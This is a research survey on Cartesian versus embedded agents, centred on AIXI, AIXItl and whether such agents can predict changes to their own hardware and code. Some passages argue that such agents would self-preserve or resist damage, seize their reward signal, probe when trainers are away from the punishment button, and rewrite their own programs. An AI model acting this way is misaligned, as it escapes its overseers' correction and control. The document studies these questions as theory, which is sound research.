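# Cartesian agents and changes to their own hardware and code

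## An agent modelled as outside its environment

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a Cartesian agent is an agent modelled as outside its environment. It interacts with the environment only by sending out actions and receiving percepts, where a percept is whatever the agent receives at one time step. The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances that act on each other. Much of the mathematics of rational choice starts from this model, which has the advantage of letting a theorist describe what an action leads to without also describing the agent.

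A real machine's reasoning runs on a substrate (its physical hardware, stored code and memory) that is part of the environment the machine acts on. The hardware can overheat, a technician can fit a faster processor, and another program can overwrite a file. Some of these events change how the machine chooses from then on, and since the early 2010s researchers have disagreed about whether a Cartesian agent could ever predict such a change.

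### Actions, percepts and policies

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the standard form of the model. Time is divided into cycles, and in each cycle the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.

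A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including histories that the agent would never bring about. For example, the policy "always press the left button" must still specify what to do after the agent has pressed the right one. A history containing actions that the policy would not have chosen is called an off-policy history. Such histories matter in practice because a machine that someone has tampered with can easily end up in one.

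Hutter also draws the model as a pair of Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One machine runs the policy and the other runs the environment. They share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other cannot access. The model is Cartesian because the environment cannot change the agent's work tape or its program.

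The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. If it has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, its total is the sum of the rewards over those cycles. If it has no fixed lifetime, the sum may grow without limit, so theorists discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) relies on this bound.

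A small example of Hutter's, which he calls HeavenHell, has all of these parts. The agent has two buttons, 0 and 1. In one possible world, pressing 1 in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 in that cycle and in every later one, whatever the agent presses afterwards, while pressing 0 first brings nothing, ever. In the other possible world the buttons swap roles. Over a lifetime of ten cycles, the right first press is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. With no last cycle and $\gamma = 0.9$ the right press again comes to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to $1/(1-0.9)$. No single policy does well in both worlds. An agent that presses the wrong button finds out at once and can do nothing about it. (An operation on the agent's own hardware can be just as final.)

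### The AIXI formula

AIXI, which Hutter first described in March 2000, is his answer to what an agent should do when it does not know which world it is in. Most of the dispute about Cartesian agents is about AIXI.

The agent's hypotheses about the world are programs that take in a string of actions and print a string of percepts. Each program $q$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is a formal version of Occam's razor and comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Once the agent has a history, it discards any program that would have printed different percepts given the same actions.

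Suppose the two-button example has only two candidate programs, a 10-bit one for the world where 1 is the right button and a 12-bit one for the world where 0 is. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one. Over ten cycles, pressing 1 then has an expected reward of 8 and pressing 0 an expected reward of 2, so AIXI presses 1. If it receives the reward, the 12-bit program is ruled out.

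Most worlds take longer than one press to give themselves away, so the agent has to look further ahead. For each action that it could take now, AIXI runs through every percept that might follow, each weighted by the programs that would print it. After each of those percepts comes another choice of action, and there AIXI assumes the best one. Then comes another round of percepts, and so on to the last cycle. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the whole thing in one line:

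$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\;U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It reads most easily from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ which, when a universal machine $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the end. Each $\sum$ to the left of it ranges over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for that cycle. The arg max at the front returns the action itself instead of its score. (The weights need not add up to one. Dividing them all by the same number would not change which action wins.)

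A more compact version appears in Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper of 2011 that writes agents of this kind as a recursion. Without its time indices, the central line is

$$v(h)=w\,u(h)+\max_{a}v(ha)$$

Here $h$ is a history that ends in a percept, $u(h)$ is the utility of that history (for AIXI, the latest reward), and $w$ is a weight that sets how much a given future step counts, which covers both discounting and a fixed horizon. The value of a history is its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. To value an action, the agent averages over the percepts that could follow it, computing the value of each resulting history in the same way.

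Both versions take a maximum over actions at every later step on every branch, even after an event such as a fire in the server room. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, identify the underlying assumption that AIXI's future versions will maximize expected utility. Hutter himself now describes the agent similarly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the world can overwrite its policy. It adapts its actions to what it perceives, using a fixed rule that maps histories to actions.

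AIXI gets this much attention because it is presented as an ideal agent. Hutter ranks one policy above another if its expected reward, calculated using the program weights, is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest by construction, and he argues that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If AIXI itself has a blind spot about its own substrate, a closer approximation to AIXI will not necessarily remove it.

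### AIXItl, and why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

No computer can run the formula, because calculating the last sum exactly would require determining whether each program will ever print the percepts in question, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, so each describes a world that a computer could simulate. Because a computer could not simulate AIXI, none of these hypotheses describes a world with a working AIXI inside it.

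Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. In the terms of computability theory that Wyeth and Hutter use, AIXI has a higher level of incomputability than the environments it considers. If a learner of this type tried to predict its own actions along with its percepts, it would therefore face a process that matches none of its hypotheses. A program can contain a computable imitation of AIXI, but how much an imitation would help is disputed.

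Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program must propose an action and estimate the reward it will go on to earn. Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward. In every cycle, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the length and time limits that has such a proof.

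AIXItl's running time is on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ per cycle, on top of the initial proof search. Even for programs of only 1,000 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$, so AIXItl is computable in principle but far too slow to use except in toy worlds. It is also far too slow to be one of the programs it considers, since each of those gets only $t$ steps. AIXItl still has the private work tape, so making AIXI computable does not by itself make the agent part of its environment.

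### The player and the game

Demski and Garrabrant explain what "outside" means with the example of Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him it is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. Alexei is clever enough to hold in his head a complete model of every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself. He may experiment to learn more about the game, but he is not working on his own brain, and he can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom.

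AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei. His counterpart, Emmy, is an embedded agent, an agent modelled as part of its environment, which computes it and can change it. Demski and Garrabrant list four characteristics of such an agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold even one complete model of the world, let alone all possible models. It can reason about and improve itself. It is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These characteristics are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is might contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her outputs end.

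Nothing in Alexei's game can alter Alexei. If a character in the game takes a blow to the head, Alexei goes on playing as well as before, whereas a blow to Emmy's head may permanently impair her reasoning. Every robot is in Emmy's position, even if its designers wrote its software as though it were in Alexei's.

### The changes at issue

Damage is the plainest case of a change to an agent's hardware or code. Commenters on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, an online essay by Nate Soares, argue over heat that causes errors in an agent's working memory and a cosmic ray that flips bits in its prediction code. Deliberate surgery also counts as damage, such as when someone removes a circuit board and the machine reasons differently after it restarts.

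Hardware changes can also increase an agent's computing power. Suppose an engineer overclocks a robot's processor, running it faster than its rated speed, so that the robot can examine two thousand plans before each move instead of one thousand. The robot will sometimes pick a different move. AIXI's formula has no term for computing time, and in AIXItl the time allowance $t$ is a constant that the designer sets at the start.

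An agent's memory can change even if its code does not. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, which can therefore modify it. If an intruder adds a false record of a thousand rewards from a certain lever, the agent will go back to that lever, even though its reasoning is unchanged.

Finally, the agent's code or goals may change, possibly through its own actions. Everitt and colleagues observe that any agent which is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, could in principle rewrite its own source code. They worry about systems that swap their goals for easier ones. A simple example would be a chess program that edited its scoring rule so that every position counted as a win. Self-modification is any action by the agent that changes its own later policy or goals,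 whether or not the action is meant to do so. The change can be accidental, as when a robot damages its own server rack by backing into it.

Rewiring an agent's arm is a milder change because it leaves the policy the same. The action carried out differs from the one the policy selected, which is called action corruption.

Hutter considered hardware in 2003. He reasoned that a malfunctioning robot will receive less reward, so a robot that maximizes reward will also maintain itself. He saw a difficulty with faults that give no warning, such as a battery that works perfectly until it is nearly empty, and concluded that an autonomous robot needs some built-in ability to survive. In this account, the robot learns to maintain itself through its percepts. For example, it learns to stay cool because low rewards tend to follow overheating. The later literature is divided on the narrower question of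 whether the agent can predict that a change to its substrate will alter its later choices.

An agent with that ability could work out, before the technician arrives, that after the operation it will press 0 in situations where it would now press 1. It could then take the rewards of those presses into account when deciding whether to unlock the door. An agent without it might foresee the technician's visit and the exact layout of the new circuits, but still value its future as though its present policy would make every choice.

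In a 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau called it a "strong, unrealistic assumption" that agents exist outside the environment. Their companion paper of that year had let the environment read the agent's code, and this one let the environment write it as well. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) then claimed that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict changes to its own source code and memory, even in principle. In 2014 the writer Rob Bensinger presented the argument to a wider readership, and several people who knew AIXI well disagreed with him. Three views came out of the exchange. The first is that the Cartesian design makes the agent unable to predict such changes, and that experience cannot correct this. Defenders of AIXI reply that a change to the agent is one more fact about the environment, which the agent can learn to deal with like any other. Orseau and Ring's own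 view is that a theory has to place the agent's code inside the world that the agent models.

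## The view that the blindness is built into the design

Bensinger argued for this view in two online essays from 2014, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* and *The Problem with AIXI*. The second is a dialogue in which a character called Rob argues with Xia, who defends AIXI. In an earlier draft of *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger explains that Rob speaks for both him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares, who also worked at MIRI, made a related case in *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, where he describes two games that he argues a robot running AIXItl cannot win.

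Bensinger argues that neither unlimited computing power nor more data would fix this blindness. He imagines that someone finds a portal to a universe with unlimited computation and uses it to run the full, uncomputable AIXI. In his view, AIXI would still mispredict how changes to its hardware would affect its reasoning.

### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

A program among AIXI's hypotheses can predict that the lights will go out at noon or that a lever will jam, but not that the agent will pull the lever less often after noon, because the pulls are its input. It must produce an output for any sequence of pulls, including sequences that will never occur.

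The formula fills in later actions by maximizing. One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that the formula contains no sum over the ways the environment might make the agent choose differently. Soares makes the same point: "AIXI assumes that in the future, it will continue being AIXI."

Ordinary learning does not change this assumption, because AIXI discards a program only for printing the wrong percepts. Suppose a robot running AIXI has overheated twenty times, and each time its faulty processor chose the wrong button. Every hypothesis takes those twenty choices as given and has to predict only the percepts that followed. A program that also explained perfectly why the choices went wrong would get no extra weight for the explanation, and its added length would reduce its weight.

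In Hutter's model, the agent's program sits on a tape that the environment cannot reach, so the blindness is not a mistake there. Soares calls the assumption about the tape a fine one for AIXI to make in that setting, but it becomes false when an engineer puts the program on a chip.

### Why knowing about the chip does not help

Bensinger accepts that such an agent could learn a lot about its own hardware. He describes an AIXItl whose only sensor is an outward-facing camera. It could study its shadow, look for a reflective surface, ram a wall and examine the dent, or find a filing cabinet full of AIXI specifications. It might eventually work out that there is a camera with a computer attached to it.

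As a more direct method, Xia proposes fitting the machine with a scanner that reports the state of each transistor as a 0 or a 1. The agent could then learn how its physical states correlate with its computations, which Xia thinks is all that anyone wanted. Rob replies that the agent could predict the scanner's output perfectly and be no better off, because when it plans, it will still assume that all its later actions come from sound reasoning about the memories it has now. It will treat the memory cells as just another object in the room, whose states happen to correlate with its thinking. Bensinger compares the computer, as AIXI would see it, to a giant pineal gland, the small organ in the brain where Descartes thought mind and body met.

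In the comments on his essay, Soares illustrates this with a cosmic ray that threatens to corrupt the code an AIXItl uses to make its predictions. The agent might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its predictions, but it would not conclude that changing the contents would change the predictions. Soares writes that it therefore "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop the ray.

Suppose a robot has ten button presses left, and button 1 pays 1 each time. After the first press a ray will hit the processor, and the damaged program will press 0 from then on, which pays nothing. A shield costs 1, so the robot ends up with 9 if it buys the shield and 1 if it doesn't. But an agent that assumes its later presses will maximize its total expects to keep pressing 1 after the hit, so it values going without the shield at 10 and doesn't buy it.

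Soares considers the answer that the agent would learn to avoid such hits because low rewards tend to follow them. He thinks this would require a miraculous coincidence, with every flipped bit lowering the expected reward. His claim seems too strong, since random damage to a working program seldom improves it. However, the agent would have to survive enough hits to notice the pattern, and it would learn only that low rewards tend to follow them. It could not tell whether a change to its code would be harmful or helpful before experiencing it.

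Another commenter had argued at length that an AIXI with a good knowledge of physics would learn all of this, but then ran into the obstacle while describing the simulation such an agent would use. Suppose the simulation covers the whole room, including the voltages on the robot's wires. It computes the physical effects of each event up to the robot's input wire, then stops until the planner supplies an action, which sets the voltage on the output wire. A simulated laser could therefore slice the robot's computer in half, cutting every path from the input wire to the output wire, and the planner would still set the output voltage.

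The same commenter later became unsure that the formula requires simulations of this kind. On the other reading, the program computes the output voltage from the physics, and the planner ignores every branch in which its own action does not match that voltage. Hutter's definition fits the first reading better, because every hypothesis takes the agent's actions as input. But a program can still ignore that input after some point, and defenders of AIXI emphasize this when they reply that a modified agent is just another computable environment.

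### Upgrades and training

Bensinger lists three symptoms of the Cartesian design. The agent cannot foresee its own death, it tends to seize control of its reward signal, and it does not improve itself, which he calls "non-self-improvement". An AIXItl might understand parts of its hardware very well and still not see the value of a modification that would help it reason. He adds that it would not necessarily see the danger in dismantling its own lower half for spare parts, or realise that when its body runs out of battery power, its mind does too.

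The formula explains why the agent has no interest in upgrades. Buying a faster processor makes sense for a robot because it will make better choices later. An agent that already assumes it will make the best choice at every later step expects no such gain from the processor and considers only its price. It would buy the processor, or anything else, if the purchase itself brought a sufficient reward.

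Xia's remedy is to train the machine in a controlled laboratory. Engineers could put it through many small, survivable modifications, for example by sticking a magnet to a fuse and letting it see that its right arm slows down. They could reward it whenever it started on something that looked like an upgrade. Xia expects the machine to end up with a correct model of which hardware changes go with which software changes.

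Rob replies that the trainers can punish only what they recognise as dangerous, so if the agent expects them to overlook some exotic hazard, it expects no punishment and ignores the hazard. He adds that the agent will notice the trainers' hands moving towards a button just before each punishment, and will have good reason to test what happens when nobody is near the button. He also argues that rewarding the agent for upgrades teaches it which movements around its hardware make people press the reward button, but not that the upgrade will alter its later actions and, through them, the world.

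Xia objects that AIXI generalizes superbly and that after eight dangerous things it will recognise the ninth. But the agent's data are about the trainers' reactions, which weakens this objection. The magnet is also an easier case than some that Xia's objection must cover. It changes how the arm carries out an action, and the slow arm is visible in the camera image. A magnet that made the program pick different actions would be harder to learn from, because the agent doesn't weight hypotheses by how well they predict its own actions.

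### Learning from other minds

People are also poor at predicting changes to their own minds. Bensinger admits that he could not say in any detail what a new hallucinogen would do to him. But he could find out what it does to mice and other people, and apply the results to himself because he regards himself as the same kind of thing. Similarly, he has seen people suffer brain damage and has drawn conclusions about a class of thinkers that includes him.

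If human brains are computable, as Bensinger assumes, AIXI could learn exactly what a stroke in a given region does to a person's decisions. But it could not apply that knowledge to itself, because none of its hypotheses describes AIXI itself. Even two identical AIXIs could not fully model each other, let alone apply to themselves what they learned from each other's damage.

A reader of the dialogue suggested a way round this. Several AIXItls would share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each could read the others' percepts through a socket. After some years, one of them might find that the shortest program explaining all the records computes every machine in the room in the same way, itself included. If an accident then filled a neighbour's record with garbage, it would expect similar garbage after a similar accident of its own. This seems possible, and it would make the agent more cautious.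 But the agent would predict only that its input would be garbage. It would still plan to respond with the best available action, as if the accident had left its own program undamaged.

Xia finally argues that any agent that understands its own embedding will presumably be a computable program, so it is already among the programs that AIXI considers. If it predicts better than the rest, AIXI will come to rely on it. Rob answers that AIXI would judge this program by how well it predicts percepts. For every program that treats the agent as a physical thing, there is a simpler one that agrees with it about the past but predicts something different after a modification. A commenter on Soares's essay added that the right programs would have to dominate before the agent had seen any modification if they were to help it decide about the first one.

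Rob's answer here is weaker than the argument from the formula. He claims that the right hypothesis has too little weight, whereas the earlier argument was that no such hypothesis exists. Evidence can correct too low a weight, and the same problem affects predictions of any unprecedented event.

*AIXI and Existential Despair*, another online essay, predicts a different problem. It accepts that a physical approximation of AIXI might take itself apart for spare parts, but treats this as a mild failure. It considers it more likely that the agent learns a reductionist model of the world, begins to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and then behaves erratically. If that is right, Bensinger underestimates what the agent can learn. But the agent is hardly better off, because a model in which its decisions have no effect gives every action the same value.

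### The Precommitment game

Soares used Botworld as a concrete setting for testing AIXItl. MIRI designed this grid world for studying robots whose programs are part of the world. Each robot carries a register machine, a simple computer with numbered storage slots called registers. One register holds the program, one receives the robot's input, and one holds its output, the command the robot will carry out.

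The Precommitment game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob (not the character in the dialogue) starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100 and shields that Rob cannot break in time. The score is the total value of what robots in the left cell are holding at the end.

Omega will swap its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has bound itself to the deal in advance. Rob's program may be enormous, so Omega reads only Rob's first eight registers instead of simulating the program. It accepts only one arrangement. One register must hold the command to drop the cargo, and the next must hold a loop that waits for the following step. These must be followed by a short program that issues the command, and then by a second waiting loop, which may lead to any code. Omega may turn away robots that would have kept the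 deal, but any robot that passes this test will certainly drop its cargo.

To win, Rob moves right in the first step and arranges its registers in the second. In the third, both robots drop their cargo. Rob picks up the \$100 in the fourth step and carries it home in the fifth. Soares published a tiny program that does this. He does not call it intelligent, since it is a fixed list of moves that he wrote knowing the rules.

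He then puts AIXItl in Rob's register machine, connects its percepts to the input register and its actions to the output register, and lets it play repeatedly so that it can learn. He argues that AIXItl will never get the \$100, even by accident, however large it is and however long it trains. It controls only what goes into the output register, so the program register always holds AIXItl, and Omega never finds the arrangement it is looking for. In an uncomputable version of Botworld, the full AIXI would fail in the same way.

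### The HeatingUp game

Few trading partners read each other's registers, so Soares adds a game in which information leaks in a more ordinary way, through heat. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1 whatever Rob does. Rob can work out how to exploit only through a long computation, which heats its hardware. Omega can measure the temperature, and it defects if and only if Rob heats up.

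The sensible course is to cooperate without thinking hard, for a payoff of 2. AIXItl runs all its candidate programs in every cycle before it acts, even to cooperate, so it is always hot and always gets 1. Over a hundred rounds, it would get 100, while a program containing only the instruction "cooperate" would get 200.

One reader thought Rob might do better by running hot on purpose. If Rob computed hard in every round and usually cooperated anyway, Omega could learn nothing from its temperature and might give up the rule. That could work against an Omega that adapts, but Soares's Omega follows its rule openly and without exception, so Rob would earn 1 per round.

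Soares, posting as So8res, returned to these problems in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015). A reader, benjyhirsch, asked why the agent could not observe facts about its place in the world, for instance through sensors that detect the heat of its own hardware. It could, and an agent of another design might use those observations to win. An AIXItl with a thermometer would detect that it was hot, but it would have no action for cooling down, because the search that picks its actions also produces the heat.

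### Objections to the games

Some readers complained that people would lose these games too. One wrote that a woman cannot will her brain into becoming a fixed list of commands or stop it from giving off heat. Soares did not think this mattered, since he was asking what an ideal artificial agent should be able to do. Another commenter doubted that people are so helpless, since someone playing HeatingUp could sit in a bath of ice water or take alcohol or sodium thiopental in full view of the other player. This reply has some force, because a person who takes a sedative to become a trustworthy partner has predicted how a physical change will affect her later choices, which is the ability that Bensinger says AIXI lacks.

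The same reader who raised the complaint about people also blamed the wiring. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs a second component, which the reader called a router, to turn the program's output into movements. If the router could not carry out "move right", no program could win. In the Precommitment game, the router cannot write to the program registers. The reader argued that if it could, the program inside would still be AIXItl.

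This is largely correct as a criticism of the Precommitment game. A robot could know everything about its own code, predict the effect of every possible edit, and still lose because it had no means of making one. Soares says the problem is that AIXItl has an output, its source code, that its output channel does not control. The game therefore shows that an AIXItl wired up in the obvious way is not the best possible player, which is what Soares set out to show. It gives little support to the further claim that AIXItl could not predict the results of an edit.

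The further claim matters once someone connects the output to the program registers, as the objection recommends. The machine runs AIXItl for one step, then runs whatever AIXItl has written. The commenter AlexMennen expected AIXItl to write something useless almost immediately, since it would start without a good model of self-modification. In his view, the same would happen to any agent that started out ignorant of its world, and Soares's small program wins only because its author knew the rules.

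Another proposal aims to let AIXItl rewrite code without the risk. AIXItl runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software, and its action at each step is a complete new program for the robot. The surrounding software saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the new program until it finishes, and then restores the backup. For safety, the new program is written in a language in which every program finishes, and it cannot access the backup. Omega's rules appear to allow this scheme, because Omega reads only eight registers and lets the last of them lead to any code, so the backup could be stored in a higher register. A similar method might work in HeatingUp if the robot could do its thinking before the game and then hand over to a program that needs little computation and always cooperates.

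This proposal answers the claim that a machine running AIXItl can never rewrite its code. It restores AIXItl before the next decision, so the assumption that it will go on being AIXItl remains true whenever it has a choice to make. It never has to predict what a changed version of itself would choose. The commenter who proposed this admitted that AIXItl would not control the backup and that the environment might interfere with the backup. The original difficulty would return if Omega insisted on a permanent change.

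Soares's main reply to proposals for rewiring is that Hutter's theorems about AIXI would no longer be the reason to expect intelligent behavior. Researchers value AIXI because they can prove things about it, such as that its model of the environment becomes more accurate as percepts come in. Those proofs assume that the same program will be running at every later step. If an agent can choose its next program, nobody can be sure that the next program will have a model of the environment at all. Such an agent might still behave intelligently, and Soares says he would be glad to see someone work out how.

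This reply does not work against the backup scheme while the backup is safe, because the same AIXItl then makes every decision. Soares also objects to leaving AIXI outside the world and using it only as a standard, with real machines scored by how closely they approach it. The usual score, which Hutter devised with Shane Legg, also assumes that a machine affects the world only through its chosen actions, so it cannot account for the heat in HeatingUp.

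Soares claims less than Bensinger does about learning. When a commenter objected to the idea that an agent using Solomonoff's rule for updating on evidence cannot learn facts about its own hardware, Soares answered, "I make no such claim here." He stood by an earlier remark that a Cartesian agent could not understand heat causing errors in its memory, but he blamed the prior, the weights that the agent gives its hypotheses before it has seen any evidence. In the technical report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, he restated the task as induction, in which an agent has to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

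## The view that a change to the agent is one more fact about the environment

Three anonymous specialists on AIXI commented on Bensinger's essays. One wrote a long reply about Bensinger's thought experiment of a robot that runs the full AIXI on an imaginary chip. The specialist concedes that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but doubts that any agent can, since people don't grasp every detail of their own minds either. People can learn how their observations depend on what they observed and did before, and in the specialist's view AIXI learns the same thing.

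### Tampering as another environment

In the specialist's main example, a modification gives action $a_1$ the effect that $a_2$ used to have, starting after time step 718. AIXI decides to stretch out its left arm and observes the right arm stretching out instead, but it still takes itself to have chosen $a_1$. A world that follows one rule up to step 718 and another afterwards is simply a different environment. If a computer could calculate both rules, some program among AIXI's hypotheses already describes that world.

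Changes to the sensors work the same way. If someone rewires the camera so that it shows everything upside down, the right hypothesis is a program that outputs inverted images. AIXI would fail only if the change followed a rule that no computer could calculate, and then every computable agent would fail too.

This reply recasts Bensinger's question about a change in how the agent chooses as one about a change in what its choices do. For a swap of two actions, the two descriptions are equivalent, because someone watching the robot cannot tell whether the electrodes altered the choice or its effect, and the rewards are the same in both cases. The program doesn't have to simulate AIXI, because it receives AIXI's choice as input and only has to flip it. So it is too strong to say that none of AIXI's hypotheses can describe the effects of tampering with its chip.

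### Successors

A swap leaves the agent in control, since it can move the left arm by choosing to move the right one. To cover changes that take control away, a commenter on Soares's essay pointed to hypotheses in which the agent's output stops affecting the world after some time. Another part of the world, which the commenter called the "successor", then controls whatever that output used to control. The original agent still makes choices in such a model, but they have no effect. It can shape later events only by influencing the successor before the switch, much like a machine that writes its own replacement.

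These hypotheses partly answer the argument from the formula. AIXI still takes a maximum at every later step, but if the world ignores the buttons, every press has the same value and the maximum does no harm. In the earlier cosmic ray example, a robot has ten presses left, and a shield that costs 1 would save it from pressing the worthless button nine times. Under a successor hypothesis, the world will behave after the hit as if the robot had pressed 0, whatever AIXI chooses. If AIXI were sure of this, it would value going without the shield at 1 and buying it at 9, so it would buy the shield.

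AlexMennen granted that AIXI has such hypotheses. But every successor in them is computable and AIXI is not, so the successor can never be AIXI itself. This matters most for slight changes. If a technician shortens the planning horizon of a true AIXI from a thousand steps to a hundred, the altered agent is still uncomputable, and no simple rule turns the old agent's choices into the new one's, so no program can exactly reproduce the successor's behavior. A program could contain an approximation, but AlexMennen argued that it would have to become more accurate, and therefore longer, as observations accumulated.

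Damage is easier to describe. For example, it takes only a few bits to describe a burnt-out processor that always outputs 0. Any machine that people could build is computable, and so are its altered versions, although simulating them might exceed the time limit that AIXItl sets for its programs.

The other objection is about timing. A successor hypothesis gains weight when it correctly predicts what the agent observes after a modification, but by then the agent has already decided whether to allow it. The ray example gives an idea of how much weight the hypothesis would need beforehand. Let $p$ be the weight of the successor hypothesis, and let the rest of the weight go to an ordinary hypothesis in which the buttons keep working. Going without the shield is then worth

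$$10(1-p)+1\cdot p=10-9p$$

Buying the shield is worth 9, so AIXI buys it only if $p$ is greater than 1/9, or odds better than 1 to 8. If the successor hypothesis is the ordinary program plus a clause about the ray, each bit of the clause halves the hypothesis's weight, so the clause must be shorter than three bits. No useful statement about cosmic rays is that short. A longer future raises the limit because AIXI has more to lose. With a million presses left, the clause could be as long as 19 bits, which is still very short.

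The commenter who proposed successors accepted that this is a real difficulty and attributed it to environments where a mistake can be permanent, in which AIXI's guarantees don't hold. AlexMennen agreed that no agent does well in all such environments. The commenter suggested giving the agent built-in instincts for self-preservation, or a guardian to protect it until it had learned enough.

The specialist also relies on training by reward and punishment, as Xia does in Bensinger's dialogue, and would have the designers deceive AIXI when necessary, as adults do with children. AIXI should be easier to raise than a teenager in one respect, because it explores no more than is strictly rational. An "optimistic" variant that explored more would be much harder to control. A pessimistic variant, the specialist says, might be really easy to control and still very capable, though someone would have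 to push it to do anything. Bensinger's objection that trainers can punish only the dangers they recognise applies to all of this.

One commenter offered another argument for this view, based on human learning. People learn facts about their own brains, and AIXI's rule for weighting hypotheses eventually predicts about as well as any computable method. If AIXI could not learn such facts using this rule, human learning would have to be uncomputable. This is a good argument about predicting percepts, but people also use what they learn about themselves to plan. A woman who knows that she chooses badly when drunk, for example, takes this into account when she plans her evening. AIXI may predict all its percepts correctly and still base its plans on choices that it will not make.

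### What AIXI does after an action it did not choose

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some of the rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware, which makes the robot misbehave. An ordinary AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms, because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

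Wyeth prefers this example to Soares's HeatingUp game. He thinks an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn their effects, including heat. If it lacks that control, he considers the game unfair to it. He sees a real difficulty only when the heat makes the machine take decisions that the agent did not intend.

Wyeth and Hutter argued for some time about whether AIXI would wreck its own hardware. Hutter always insisted that it would not, and said that people used to believe they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Wyeth noted that people can stick electrodes into a brain, observe the changed behavior, and infer that thinking is physical, and he wondered whether AIXI could make the same discovery. In 2024 he published an explanation that they had been unable to agree because they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

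The definitions agree on every history that AIXI can produce by itself but differ on off-policy histories, which contain an action that AIXI would never have chosen. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward does not determine what it does after such an action.

On one definition, AIXI takes the history as given and chooses the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to sitting in an armchair watching a dumb friend play a video game badly, and then taking over the controller. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes. Likewise, this kind of AIXI, which this report calls an "armchair agent", treats its own corrupted actions as somebody's poor choices and learns nothing about electrodes from them.

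On the other definition, AIXI ignores the record of its past actions and works out what it would have done. It starts from the first step, where it has no history, and calculates its choice $a^*_1$. It combines this with the first percept $e_1$, which it remembers, and calculates its second choice, and so on up to the present:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1a^*_2e_2\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed tie-breaking rule so that it always gives exactly one action. The recomputing agent acts as if $a^*_1$ to $a^*_{t-1}$ were its real past actions. The extra work multiplies the running time by about $t$. Wyeth now calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the radiation hardening of electronics.

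Wyeth notes a similarity to the environments in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021), which simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do in situations that may never arise. One of these environments gives a reward of 1 at the start if the agent would choose action $a$ after a history in which it had already chosen $b$. If two agents choose $a$ at every step they actually take, this history never occurs, but if only one of them would choose $a$ after it, only that agent gets the reward. An agent's behavior on off-policy histories can therefore affect its reward even if nobody tampers with the agent.

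Alexander and colleagues also describe a "reality check", which makes an agent compare the actions in its history with those it would have taken. The agent acts as before if they all match, but repeats one fixed action from then on if any differ. In an ordinary environment, the check never changes what the agent does. But after a single corrupted action, a robot with this rule would repeat the fixed action forever, whereas Wyeth's agent would continue to choose its actions.

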